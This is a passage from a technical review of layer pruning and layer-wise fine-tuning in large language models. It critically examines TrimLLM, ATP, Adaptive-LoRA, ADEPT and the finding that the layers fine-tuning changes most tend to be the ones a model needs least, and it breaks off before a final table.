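| Trainable sublayers at the start | Calibration scan only | Activation norm only | Scan, with norm to break ties |
|---|---|---|---|
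| 64 | 85% | 90% | 70% |
| 32 | 60% | 85% | 55% |
| 16 | 55% | 85% | 50% |
| 8 | 70% | 90% | 60% |

With 16 trainable sublayers, the tie-breaker reduces the final size only from 55 to 50 percent. Freezing 48 sublayers instead of none reduces the final size from 70 to 50 percent. Training only eight sublayers also hurts, presumably because they have less capacity to learn the task.

Besides forgetting, a simple explanation for this pattern is that training fewer sublayers concentrates what the model learns about medicine in them. When all 64 sublayers train, each can learn part of the task, so none is easy to remove. When only 16 train, the loop can drop frozen sublayers without losing what the model learned. If this is right, sparse updating partly determines which sublayers matter for medicine.

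Hu and colleagues report that the initial scores correlate highly with the later ones, and infer that the first scan can predict which sublayers will survive. But training only the sublayers that scored well at first puts the new skills in those sublayers, which should raise their later scores. The correlation could then be high even if the first ranking were arbitrary. The first ranking may have been nearly arbitrary on MedMCQA, since LLaMA-7B was still guessing during the first scan. One could test whether the ranking matters by training 16 randomly chosen sublayers and checking whether the half-size model does any worse.

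Other methods can select which layers to train even when the model answers no better than chance. *Efficient Layer-wise LLM Fine-tuning for Revision Intention Prediction* (2025) trains only the layers whose gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the layer's weights, exceeds a threshold. A model answering at chance still has a loss, and therefore a gradient. *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) uses a cosine score to select a fixed set of layers before fine-tuning, and tests whether the model retains its other abilities. *LAET* (2025) tunes the layers it finds most effective for a specialized task and freezes the others. All three methods keep the frozen layers in the model, so they reduce the resources needed for training but not the size of the model.

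Choosing which layers to train well may not require a domain-specific ranking. In *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) removed the last eight layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and then fine-tuned it on general instructions. Fine-tuning all the remaining layers with LoRA gave a mean accuracy of 52.7 percent on eight tests. Training only the last three remaining layers and the output matrix, which turns the final vector into token probabilities, gave 58.1 percent. On the full model, the two methods were almost equal, at 63.5 and 63.4 percent.

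The comparison isn't entirely fair to LoRA, which had 15.7 million trainable weights while the other method had 1.18 billion. Lu, Cheng and colleagues also used a learning rate of 0.00001 for both methods, and LoRA usually needs a higher rate than ordinary training. Still, a rule that ignores the domain recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. In a later version of the paper, they report that removing the final layers and training this way beats existing pruning methods by 4.3 to 9.6 percent on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

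### One cut or many small ones

Hu and colleagues treat gradual removal as essential. Their tables don't include the experiment that would show this, in which the same 32 sublayers go at once and the model then trains for just as long. Lu, Cheng and colleagues ran a similar comparison while removing a quarter of two models, eight layers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and six from Gemma 2 2B Instruct. The "several at a time" runs removed four layers per step in Llama and three in Gemma, with fine-tuning after each step:

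| Model and fine-tuning method | How they chose layers | One cut (%) | Several at a time (%) | One at a time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LoRA | From the last backward | 52.7 | 54.6 | 54.4 |
| Llama, LoRA | Taylor score | 48.0 | 50.6 | 48.7 |
| Gemma, LoRA | From the last backward | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.0 |
| Gemma, LoRA | Taylor score | 50.7 | 45.6 | 49.5 |
| Llama, last three layers and output matrix | From the last backward | 58.1 | – | 58.6 |
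| Llama, last three layers and output matrix | Taylor score | 57.0 | – | 37.5 |

Removing layers backward from the last one drops the same layers at any pace, so those rows isolate the effect of removing them gradually, which ranges from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 1.9. The layers selected by Taylor score can change after each round of training, and those results vary much more, with one falling from 57.0 to 37.5 percent.

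Lu, Cheng and colleagues conclude that removing layers in steps isn't worthwhile, and suggest that too much training makes the model forget. Forgetting can't be the main cause of the collapse, because the model whose layers were removed from the last backward had as many rounds of the same training and scored 58.6. More likely, the score became misleading once training had changed only the last few layers. TrimLLM also rescores a partly trained model after each epoch, but it measures accuracy directly instead of estimating damage from gradients, which should make it less vulnerable to this problem.

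With enough retraining, removing half of a model's layers at once can work better than removing them gradually. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) removed 16 layers from a 32-layer model and trained the rest to imitate the original. Removing all 16 at once gave better results on MMLU, HellaSwag and code generation, even though it used about 30 billion training tokens and the gradual version used 86.4 billion. *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025), which pruned weights rather than layers, found that gradual removal worked better for transformers and at high pruning rates.

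A domain dataset is far smaller than 30 billion tokens, so a developer who wants a half-size medical model may still have reason to drop layers gradually. But the benefit may come mainly from the extra epochs and from rescoring the layers after each drop. Rescoring can help even without training, as earlier sections showed.

### What the training costs

Hu and colleagues estimate the cost by assuming that every sublayer takes the same time c to train for one epoch. If a model has N sublayers and the loop drops one per epoch until n have gone, the total is

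T₁ = c · n · (N − (n − 1)/2)

because the first epoch trains N sublayers, the next N − 1, and so on. If the loop drops two per epoch, it runs half as many epochs and the total is

T₂ = c · (n/2) · (N − n/2 + 1)

Halving LLaMA-7B means N = 64 and n = 32, so T₁ = 1,552c and T₂ = 784c. One epoch of full fine-tuning requires 64c, so the two schedules are equivalent to 24.25 and 12.25 such epochs. In Hu and colleagues' timings, sparse updating takes about 60 percent as long as full fine-tuning, which lowers these figures to about 14.6 and 7.4.

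Hu and colleagues say the faster schedule takes the equivalent of about five epochs, not 7.4. Their measurements on SciQ may explain the difference. Eight epochs took 16.5 hours with full fine-tuning, 10.0 with sparse updating and 6.5 with TrimLLM, or about 40 percent of the time for full fine-tuning. Multiplying 12.25 by 0.4 gives 4.9. But both numbers already include the time saved because the model shrinks, so this calculation would count that saving twice.

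The timings still suggest that the faster schedule takes less time than 7.4 epochs of full fine-tuning. If eight epochs of TrimLLM take 6.5 hours, the 16 epochs of the faster schedule should take at most 13 hours, equivalent to 6.3 epochs of full fine-tuning, and somewhat less because the later models are smaller. The equation also doesn't fit these timings well. With one drop per epoch, it predicts about 9.4 hours for the run that took 6.5.

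Neither formula includes the calibration scans. The faster schedule needs 848 removal tests, counting the 64 before training. With 200 calibration questions per test, the scans require about 170,000 answers. Training on a question takes roughly three times as much computation as answering it, and the later tests run on smaller models. The scans would therefore take about as much computation as four epochs of full training on SciQ, which has around 12,000 training questions, but only about a quarter of an epoch on MedMCQA, which has over 180,000.

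A model with fewer layers runs faster on any hardware because it has fewer steps to compute. TrimLLM raised LLaMA-7B's speed from 42.3 to 103.1 tokens per second on an A100, a data-center GPU, and from 13.4 to 26.8 on an RTX 3090, a consumer card. AWQ, a method that stores weights with four bits each, was faster than TrimLLM on the A100, at 115.3 tokens per second, but slowed the model to 7.9 on the RTX 3090, which lacked the necessary hardware support. Applying AWQ to TrimLLM's half-size model reduced its memory to about an eighth of the original and raised its speed on the A100 to 188.7 tokens per second, though accuracy on MedMCQA fell from 53.1 to 49.2 percent.

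### Which sublayers go

For each task, Hu and colleagues plotted the first 32 sublayers dropped from LLaMA-7B, in order. They take the differences between tasks as evidence for layer-wise specialization, but these are hard to interpret without a second run on the same task. Two MedMCQA runs might also differ, because one unlucky calibration sample changes which sublayers the model trains with afterwards and therefore every later score.

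The loop's preference for dropping MLP sublayers, noted earlier, held on every task shown. It is the opposite of the usual finding in models that generate text, where attention is the easier part to remove. Lei, He and colleagues (2025), in *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers*, found the same reversal in models for document search. These models turn a query or a document into a single vector, and the search returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. Lei and colleagues chose sublayers by cosine score on C4 and measured how well the shortened models ranked documents on 13 test collections. The score runs from 0 to 100:

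| Removed | Finished search model, no retraining | Base model, trained for search after the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| 8 attention sublayers | 54.3 | 53.8 |
| 16 attention sublayers | 2.7 | 53.7 |
| 8 MLP sublayers | 57.2 | 55.9 |
| 16 MLP sublayers | 24.7 | 55.3 |
| 16 whole layers | 12.9 | 52.6 |

The models in the columns start from different versions of Mistral 7B, but the contrast is far too large to be explained by that. Removing 16 attention sublayers from a finished search model destroys its performance, while a model trained without them loses 2.4 points. Attention therefore has high necessity in the finished model, even though a model can learn to do without most of it during training.

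Lei and colleagues attribute the reversal to the task. A search model has to use attention to gather the meaning of a whole text into one vector, whereas a model that generates text one token at a time can often rely on nearby words. Answering a multiple-choice question resembles search because the model reads a long prompt and then makes a single choice. TrimLLM's tendency to drop MLP sublayers could therefore reflect the format of its tests rather than where a model stores medical knowledge.

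The last row of the table is more directly relevant to specialization. Half of the layers, chosen using ordinary web pages, were nearly unnecessary for a task the base model had never performed. Removing the last 16 layers instead gave a slightly better score of 53.0. TrimLLM's half-size medical model might likewise have stayed accurate because almost any single task can be done without the layers it dropped.

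Research on pruning reasoning models supports the same conclusion. *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming* (2026) presents LayerTrim, which keeps attention intact and trims the MLPs in layers with low cosine scores. Its calibration data contained only worked solutions to competition mathematics problems. At the larger of two pruning levels, it beat the best competing method by an average of 6.8 to 21.4 points in three models, and it also did better on science questions and programming. If each field relied on different parts of the MLPs, choosing what to trim using only mathematics should have put LayerTrim at a disadvantage in science and programming.

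### Medical models on legal questions

The results that seem to support specialization most strongly come from testing each trimmed model outside its own field. Hu and colleagues took the versions of LLaMA-7B with 40 percent of the original size and ran each of them on all five tests:

| Trained and trimmed on | PIQA | SciQ | MedMCQA | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (full model) | 77.4 | 89.7 | 22.4 | 32.1 | 33.6 |
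| PIQA | 77.6 | 81.1 | 14.4 | 17.8 | 18.2 |
| SciQ | 61.5 | 91.2 | 18.9 | 13.0 | 16.5 |
| MedMCQA | 54.9 | 78.2 | 47.5 | 12.4 | 14.8 |
| Law | 62.4 | 73.1 | 9.1 | 39.5 | 18.3 |
| Finance | 55.3 | 72.5 | 13.8 | 21.7 | 41.3 |

The medical model scores 12.4 percent on law, and the legal model scores 9.1 percent on medicine. Each apparently lost ability in the other field, as one would expect if the loop had removed the layers that field depends on.

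Loss of knowledge alone can't explain these scores, because all 12 scores outside a model's own field on the medical, legal and financial tests are below the 25 percent that guessing would give. Hu and colleagues used LM-Eval, which normally takes the most probable of the listed options as the answer. The low scores suggest that the models instead had to write an answer, and often wrote something that the scoring program couldn't match to an option. A model that strongly favored one position in the list could also score low if the correct answer was rarely there.

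The medical model's score of 12.4 percent on law doesn't show how much of the original model's legal knowledge it lost, because the score is the product of two factors: the share of questions on which the model gives a usable answer, and its accuracy on those questions. The model would score about 12.4 percent if it had lost all of that knowledge, guessed at random (25 percent accuracy), and gave a usable answer half of the time. It would score about the same if it had lost none of it, was as accurate as the original model (32.1 percent), and gave a usable answer 39 percent of the time.

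Hu and colleagues also ran the medical and legal models on a second test from each field. On PubMedQA, which asks yes, no or maybe questions about medical research, the medical model scored 58.9 percent and the original model scored 5.2. On LegalBench, the legal model scored 49.4 percent, the original model 44.9 and the medical model 19.8. Hu and colleagues conclude that a layer that matters little in one field probably matters little in a closely related one.

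The legal model, which had no medical training and had lost 60 percent of its size, scored 34.5 percent on PubMedQA, 29 points higher than the original model. It can't have learned medicine from court cases, so it must have learned to give a short answer from a list. Much of the medical model's gain probably has the same source. About 55 percent of the correct answers in PubMedQA are "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would do almost as well as the medical model.

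Even a real loss of knowledge might have come from the training and not from the removal of layers. Lu, Cheng and colleagues kept the removed layers fixed and changed only the training data. They took the last eight layers out of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained the remainder on one of two sets of general instructions or on exam questions from MMLU:

| Training data | HellaSwag (%) | ARC-Easy (%) | MMLU (%) | CMMLU, exams in Chinese (%) | Mean of eight tests (%) |
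|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, general instructions | 55.4 | 74.2 | 67.5 | 55.2 | 59.8 |
| Alpaca, general instructions | 53.2 | 72.6 | 65.7 | 55.2 | 58.1 |
| MMLU training questions | 27.1 | 34.3 | 58.9 | 52.7 | 41.7 |

Training on exam questions lowered HellaSwag accuracy almost to the chance level of 25 percent, even though all three models had lost the same layers. The exam-trained model retained the most accuracy on other exams, including exams in a different language. Training a shortened model on a narrow dataset can evidently teach it one kind of test at the expense of others, whichever layers it still has.

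This experiment doesn't show how much a full-size model would forget if trained on the same data, and it might forget less. Pruning for one domain also doesn't always ruin the others. *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models* (2025) removes neurons that seem irrelevant to a chosen language, domain and task, with no training afterwards, and reports minimal loss in both specialized and general abilities. This may be possible only because neurons are much smaller than sublayers, so the method can be more selective about what it removes. But the result gives some reason to suspect that fine-tuning caused the forgetting in TrimLLM's case.

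Two controls would help distinguish between these explanations, but Hu and colleagues report neither. The first is to fine-tune a full-size model on medicine and test it on law. If it also scored around 12 percent, the missing layers would not be the cause of the collapse. The second is the stricter test described earlier, in this case training a model on medicine with the sublayers that TrimLLM chose for law.

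### Other ways to prune while tuning

Two methods similar to TrimLLM differ in when they choose which layers to drop. *GradPruner* (2026) uses gradients from the first steps of fine-tuning to decide which layers to prune, and its tests include removing six of 16 layers from Llama 3.2 1B and 16 of 40 from LLaMA 2 13B. Like the gradient-based choice of trainable layers, this avoids relying on accuracy that the model doesn't yet have. In *Iterative Layer Pruning for Efficient Translation Inference*, Moslem, Al Farouq and Kelleher (2025) repeatedly remove layers from Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model, to specialize it in translation from Czech to German and from English to Egyptian Arabic. They report that the pruned models are much smaller and faster and match the baselines' translation quality.

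A method that can change its mind is ATP, which Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *All-in-One Tuning and Structural Pruning for Domain-Specific LLMs*, built for medicine and law. It removes channels instead of whole sublayers and makes its choices throughout LoRA training:

1. A small separate network proposes which channels to keep. It learns from the loss that the model would have without the others, and from a penalty for missing the target size.
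2. The model trains with the original weights of the rejected channels switched off. Their LoRA weights stay active, so a rejected channel can still improve and return.
3. A second penalty pushes the LoRA weights of rejected channels toward zero.
4. After a set number of steps, the choice becomes final and the second penalty grows stronger. At the end of training, the rejected channels contribute almost nothing, and ATP deletes them.

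In TrimLLM, by contrast, a sublayer that the loop drops after a misleading scan never comes back.

Lu, Wang and colleagues compared ATP with two methods that prune first and fine-tune afterwards. The table shows how much of the full fine-tuned model's performance each version of LLaMA 2 7B kept, averaged over the measures for each field:

| Method | Medicine, 40% removed | Medicine, 50% removed | Law, 40% removed | Law, 50% removed |
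|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATP | 84.8% | 81.4% | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SliceGPT | 75.8% | 70.5% | 43.0% | 41.3% |
| LLM-Pruner | 74.9% | 63.6% | 64.3% | 57.8% |

Most of this advantage comes from perplexity and summarization. On MedNLI, a test of whether one clinical statement follows from another, ATP scored 71.5 percent with 40 percent of the model removed, while SliceGPT scored 72.3 and the full model 84.9. With half of LLaMA 3 8B removed, SliceGPT led on that test by more than six points. The three methods also differ in how they score channels, so the results don't show that pruning during training caused ATP's advantage.

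Lu, Wang and colleagues also tested the timing more directly. They trained the channel-selecting network on the original LLaMA 2 7B, before any fine-tuning, and compared its choices for medicine with those that ATP made during fine-tuning. Depending on the layer, 20 to 55 percent of the decisions differed. Two random selections that each keep half of the channels would differ on 50 percent, so in some layers the choices made before fine-tuning barely predicted the later ones.

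Some of that difference may be noise, since Lu, Wang and colleagues note that a small share of the decisions changes with the calibration sample. There are also far more channels than sublayers, and channels are more interchangeable. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the assumption behind TrimLLM's sparse updates, that a ranking made before fine-tuning predicts which parts a medical model will need afterward. TrimLLM cannot later correct for a wrong ranking in the 48 sublayers that the first scan freezes, because they are never updated on medical data.

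## Scoring a layer by how much fine-tuning changes it

Removal tests and activation scores describe a model at one point in its training. A developer can also fine-tune every layer on the target field and measure how much each layer's weights change, which is called the layer's plasticity. This takes one short training run instead of many removal tests, but in most small and medium-sized transformers, the layers that change most tend to be the ones the model relies on least.

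### Measuring the weight change

With LoRA, the measurement works as follows:

1. Attach additions of the same rank to the same weight matrices in every layer. Such additions are also called adapters.
2. Fine-tune the model on the target task.
3. For each matrix, multiply B by A, along with any fixed scaling factor the software applies, to get the full update ΔW.
4. For each layer, take the Frobenius norm of its updates, treating them as one large matrix.

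The sizes of A and B are not meaningful on their own. If B is the column (3, 4) and A is the row (1, 0), their product has a norm of 5. A column of (30, 40) and a row of (0.1, 0) give the same product, although B is ten times as long.

Every layer also has to be trainable. The sublayers that TrimLLM freezes would have a plasticity of zero, even if training them would have changed them a lot.

### Needed early, changed late

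Abbes and colleagues measured necessity and plasticity on ten tasks covering code, mathematics, science, general knowledge, common sense, reading and long documents. For each model and task, they ranked the layers by both measures and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of layers and d is the difference between a layer's two ranks. Identical rankings give +1 and opposite rankings give −1. The four-layer toy model in the first section ranks its layers 1, 2, 4, 3 by necessity and 4, 3, 2, 1 by plasticity, which gives −0.8.

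The table shows the average over the ten tasks. Besides transformers, it includes Mamba and RWKV, which replace attention with a running summary that each layer updates token by token. It also includes Zamba2, which combines Mamba layers with attention.

| Model | Layers | Correlation | Without the first layer | With full fine-tuning instead of LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 28 | −0.25 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
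| Qwen3 1.7B | 28 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.45 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | −0.23 | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | −0.30 | −0.24 | −0.25 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.23 |
| Qwen3 32B | 64 | +0.07 | +0.10 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | −0.74 | −0.69 | −0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | −0.48 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | −0.62 | −0.59 | −0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | +0.01 | +0.05 | – |
| Mamba, four sizes up to 2.8B | 24–64 | +0.22 to +0.28 | +0.20 to +0.29 | +0.11 to +0.41 (three sizes) |
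| RWKV6 3B | 32 | +0.54 | – | +0.42 |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 64 | −0.02 | – | – |
| Zamba2 2.7B | 54 | +0.05 | – | +0.05 |

The correlation between a layer's weight change and its necessity is negative in every transformer up to 14 billion parameters. In Qwen3 8B, the first layer accounts for 60 percent of the total necessity, while the largest weight changes are usually in the last eight layers. In the Mamba models, fine-tuning changes the middle layers most and necessity is highest at the two ends, but the two rankings still agree slightly.

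Some of these correlations are too small to mean much individually. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of 40 layers has a standard deviation of 1/√39, or 0.16. Averaging over ten tasks reduces this only partly, because a model's profile is similar across tasks. Qwen3 14B's −0.06 is therefore indistinguishable from zero, whereas the Llama results up to 8B are clearly negative. The Mamba results are individually weak and count as evidence mainly because all four have the same sign.

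Abbes and colleagues attribute the rank correlation's drift toward zero in the two largest transformers to changes in plasticity. In Qwen3 32B, training changes a group of early layers a lot as well as the last few, so the two rankings partly overlap. This explanation fits Llama 3.1 70B less well, since the largest changes on most of its tasks are still near the output. The correlation may also drift because a deeper model has more middle layers with nearly equal necessity. The order of those layers is partly noise, but a rank correlation gives it as much weight as the order of the layers that matter.

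### Checks on the negative correlation

LoRA might restrict training to unusual places, so Abbes and colleagues repeated the measurement on 13 models with full fine-tuning. The sign of the correlation stayed the same in all 13, and also when they divided each update by the size of the original weights to keep a layer from scoring high just because its weights are large.

But the plasticity rankings from LoRA and full fine-tuning are less similar in larger models. The correlation between them falls from 0.96 in Qwen3 0.6B to 0.39 in Qwen3 14B. In the 14B model, the correlation between necessity and plasticity is −0.06 with LoRA and −0.23 with full fine-tuning. Some of the drift toward zero may therefore come from LoRA, but there are no full fine-tuning results for the 32B and 70B models to check this.

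Leaving out the first layer changes the average for transformers up to 14B only from −0.39 to −0.35, so this one extreme layer doesn't cause the whole effect.

LoRA may update only some of the matrices in a layer, while a removal test takes out the whole layer, so in a third check Abbes and colleagues compared attention with attention and MLP with MLP. The correlations stayed negative in Llama 3.1 8B, at −0.58 for attention and −0.27 for the MLPs. In Qwen3 8B, the negative correlation nearly disappeared for attention (−0.07) and reversed for the MLPs (+0.15). Anyone who ranks sublayers, as TrimLLM does, therefore can't assume that the needed ones change least.

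In Zamba2, the nine attention blocks make up 17 percent of the layers and receive 36 percent of the LoRA changes, but account for only 10 percent of the necessity. The model's near-zero correlation may therefore mask two kinds of layers that behave differently.

### The curvature argument

Abbes and colleagues explain the opposition partly by the shape of the loss around the original weights. Consider a layer with a single weight w. If training changes it by a small amount δ, the loss is approximately

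Loss(δ) = L₀ + gδ + ½hδ²

Here L₀ is the original loss, g is the slope, and h is the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes. When h is positive, the loss forms a bowl, and training moves the weight to the bottom, where δ = −g/h. For a given slope, the weight changes less when the curvature is higher.

Removing the layer resembles setting the weight to zero, which means δ = −w. This raises the loss by −gw + ½hw². If w is large, the second term dominates, and higher curvature makes removal more harmful. With a slope of 1 and an original weight of 3, the two measures behave as follows:

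| Layer | Curvature h | Change during training | Rise in loss on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep bowl | 10 | 0.1 | 42 |
| Shallow bowl | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

The steep layer has higher necessity and lower plasticity. If early layers tend to be steep and late layers shallow, necessity and plasticity are negatively correlated. To test this, Abbes and colleagues measured the average squared gradient in each layer, a rough substitute for curvature. In the transformers, this average was high where necessity was high and plasticity was low, but in the Mamba models it was not negatively related to plasticity.

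The argument has limits even as an approximation. The formula may be inaccurate for a change as large as removing a layer, and a short fine-tuning run may stop well before the loss reaches its minimum. The argument also doesn't explain why the loss should be steep in the early layers.

For that, Abbes and colleagues turn to the structure of the transformer. Its input enters the residual stream once, at the bottom, and every later layer builds on what the early layers add. A Mamba layer has its own gate that depends on the current token, so they argue that no single layer has the same privileged position. They also give a formal proof, but several of its assumptions are observations about trained models and not consequences of the design:

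- The first layer adds a vector at least κ times as long as any later layer does. The support for a large κ is the first layer's high share of necessity, which is part of what the proof is meant to explain.
- More than half of the training signal that LoRA can easily use lies in the upper half of the model. This comes close to assuming that plasticity is concentrated there.
- Necessity falls and plasticity rises steadily with depth. Without some such condition on the shape of the two profiles, a concentration at opposite ends need not produce a negative rank correlation.

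The proof's guarantee is also weak for realistic models. The proof shows that the lower half of an L-layer model holds at least κ/(κ + L(1 + β)ᴸ) of the total necessity, where β limits how strongly any layer can respond to a change in its input. With 32 layers, β = 0.1 and κ = 10, this minimum is about 1.5 percent.

Abbes and colleagues propose a more informative experiment, which is to train a transformer that receives the original token vectors again at every layer. If necessity and plasticity still ran in opposite directions across the layers, the cause couldn't be that token vectors normally enter only at the first layer.

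### Adaptive-LoRA

If fine-tuning mostly changes late layers, it might seem best to put adapters there. Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, instead train the layers whose removal affects the original model most, many of which are early. Their method, Adaptive-LoRA, has four steps:

1. Take about 30 inputs from the task. For each one, record p, the probability that the original model gives to its own most likely next token.
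2. In each layer, set the attention output to zero and record the new probability of that token, p_A. Restore attention, then do the same for the MLP to get p_M.
3. Score the layer by the average of |p − p_A| + |p − p_M|.
4. Attach LoRA to the highest-scoring layers, usually about 30 percent of them, and train only those adapters. The other layers stay in the model unchanged.

This score resembles necessity, but it uses the model's predicted token whether or not that token is correct. Because it takes absolute values, a layer also counts as important if removing it makes the model more confident. On 500 labeled questions, scoring with the correct token instead of the predicted one selected mostly the same layers (Jaccard overlap of 0.81) and changed final accuracy by only 0.2 points. Scoring takes 20 to 62 seconds on an A100.

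In the main experiment, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 10,000 commonsense questions. Training adapters in 8 of its 28 layers gave an average accuracy of 59.1 percent on eight tests, compared with 56.9 percent for adapters of the same rank in all 28. The 8-layer version had 3.5 times fewer adapter weights. They used 250 calibration inputs and one random seed.

The advantage is less convincing in other models. Qwen2.5 3B improved from 66.9 to 68.8 percent, but almost 90 percent of the gain came from PIQA, the everyday physics test. On that test, ordinary LoRA scored 60.6 percent at rank 16 and 76.0 percent at rank 8, which suggests the rank-16 run went badly. With Qwen3 8B, the methods tied at 82.5 percent. With Qwen3 32B, Adaptive-LoRA scored 87.1 percent and ordinary LoRA 87.3. Over three seeds, Adaptive-LoRA's average gain in both models was about 0.2 points, so at these sizes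 it mainly reduces the number of adapter weights.

To see whether the choice of layers mattered, Zuo and colleagues trained equal numbers of layers chosen in different ways. They used a 36-layer model and Chinese instructions, and measured perplexity:

| Layers trained | Adaptive-LoRA | First layers | Last layers | Random layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.05 | 21.06 | 24.86 | 24.62 |
| 12 | 12.32 | 14.06 | 15.00 | 16.42 |
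| 28 | 6.97 | 6.55 | 8.04 | 7.30 |
| 36 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 |

Choosing layers by score helped considerably when training 12 layers, but taking the first layers worked equally well when training four and better when training 28. Training all 36 worked far better than training any smaller number. Zuo and colleagues suggest that adapting fewer layers improved accuracy by limiting overfitting, but there was no such benefit in this experiment.

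### Weight changes and output effects

The Adaptive-LoRA results seem to conflict with the negative correlations above. Zuo and colleagues compared their removal scores with each layer's contribution after training, using Qwen2.5 0.5B and five adapter settings. The Spearman correlations were positive, from 0.63 to 0.89, and five of the top seven layers were the same in every setting.

The difference lies in what they measured after training. Abbes and colleagues measured how much the weights changed. Zuo and colleagues intervened on the output of each attention and MLP block and recorded how much the trained model's prediction changed. A block's output includes what it already did before fine-tuning, so a layer can have a large effect on the prediction even if training barely altered it.

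Suppose an early layer contributes 10 units to an answer before training and 10.2 afterwards, while a late layer goes from 1 unit to 2. The early layer has the larger effect both times, so ranking the layers by output gives the same order before and after training. But training changed the late layer's contribution by 1 unit and the early layer's by only 0.2. If the weight changes follow the same pattern, ranking the layers by plasticity gives the opposite order.

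Another measurement by Zuo and colleagues supports this explanation. MLPs accounted for 57 to 60 percent of the output effect in the trained models and 56 to 60 percent in the model without adapters, so the measure mostly reflects what the blocks did before fine-tuning. To isolate the effect of training, they replaced single block outputs in the trained model with those recorded with the adapters off. The MLP share then rose to between 62 and 64 percent. The right layer ranking to compare with plasticity would come from this replacement test, preferably run on the same model.

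Neither plasticity nor necessity reliably identifies the best layers to train. Abbes and colleagues trained adapters in only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked layers, about a sixth of the model, and averaged accuracy over multiple-choice tests. In Llama 3.1 8B, training the most plastic layers, which change most when all layers can train, gave 47.1 percent, while training the least plastic gave 54.9. Training the most necessary layers gave 55.5 percent, against 51.7 for the least necessary. In Qwen3 8B, the low-ranked layers did better by both measures, by 2.2 points for plasticity and 6.9 for necessity.

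### Forgetting an earlier task

Which layers change during training may also affect how much a model forgets. Abbes and colleagues fine-tuned models on one task, A, and then on another, B. In both rounds, they trained either the layers that were most plastic on task A or the layers that were least plastic. They measured forgetting by dividing the perplexity on task A after the second round by the perplexity on task A before that round.

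The last column below is the average perplexity times the average ratio, a rough estimate of how well the model still does task A. Each cell shows the result for the most plastic layers first and the least plastic second.

| Model | Perplexity on A before training on B | Forgetting ratio | Approximate perplexity on A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.87 / 2.24 | 6.83 / 2.67 | 12.8 / 6.0 |
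| Qwen3 4B | 1.52 / 1.98 | 2.66 / 2.22 | 4.0 / 4.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.39 / 1.55 | 2.85 / 2.18 | 4.0 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.01 / 2.22 | 2.67 / 2.19 | 5.4 / 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.80 / 2.05 | 2.86 / 2.57 | 5.1 / 5.3 |
| All transformers | 1.71 / 2.00 | 3.24 / 2.33 | 5.5 / 4.7 |
| All Mamba-style models | 6.53 / 6.73 | 2.11 / 2.00 | 13.8 / 13.5 |

The forgetting ratio is higher for the most plastic layers in all five transformers. Abbes and colleagues conclude that the two tasks compete for the same few late layers, so learning task B partly overwrites what the model learned from task A. In the Mamba-style models, the average difference is small and not statistically significant, although it is positive in some models and negative in others.

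Training the most plastic layers also taught the transformers task A better, so they had more to forget. Abbes and colleagues reply that a 17 percent advantage in perplexity can't explain a 39 percent disadvantage in the forgetting ratio. It can't explain all of it, but on the scale of the loss the initial advantage is about half as large as the gap in forgetting, so it could explain a substantial part. Much of the average difference also comes from Qwen3 0.6B. In Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, training the least plastic layers led to less forgetting but left the models slightly worse at task A.

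Abbes and colleagues recommend keeping adapters out of the early layers, where necessity is high, or protecting those layers when a model learns several tasks in turn. Their experiment doesn't support keeping adapters out, because in most of these transformers the least plastic layers tend to be the more necessary ones, and training them caused less forgetting. Protecting early layers may still make sense, since changing them could damage general abilities, but this experiment measured only how well the models retained task A.

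Abbes and colleagues also tried elastic weight consolidation, which trains all layers but penalizes changes to weights that mattered for the earlier task. It reduced forgetting the most in the two Mamba models they tested, but training only the least plastic layers worked better in Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 3B. They did not test training different layers for tasks A and B, which would be the most direct way to stop the second task from overwriting the first.

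### ADEPT

In *ADEPT*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) try to protect general abilities by adding layers. They first run a removal test on general text and instructions, which shows that the early layers are the most necessary and that necessity falls with depth. They then copy the lowest-scoring layers and set the copies' output weights to zero. The copies add nothing to the residual stream at first, so the enlarged model initially gives exactly the same answers as the original.

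Training on mathematics or medicine then changes the copies. Within each copy, ADEPT estimates from gradients how much each group of weights matters for general text, and gives the group a learning rate of

rate = 2 · (1 − importance) · base rate

A group with an importance of 0.2 gets 1.6 times the base learning rate, and one with an importance of 0.8 gets 0.4 times. ADEPT recalculates these values periodically during training.

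Training all of Llama 3 8B's weights on medical text raised its accuracy on MedQA, a medical exam, from 58.9 to 59.2 percent but lowered its MMLU accuracy from 65.3 to 59.2 percent. Training it with ADEPT instead raised MedQA accuracy to 61.2 percent and left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged at 65.2 percent. The pattern was similar in three Qwen3 models and when the training data were mathematical.

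These results don't show how much the choice of layers contributed, because ADEPT also adds weights and adjusts the learning rates. The closest comparison leaves out the adjusted rates and sets layers copied by necessity against layers inserted at regular intervals:

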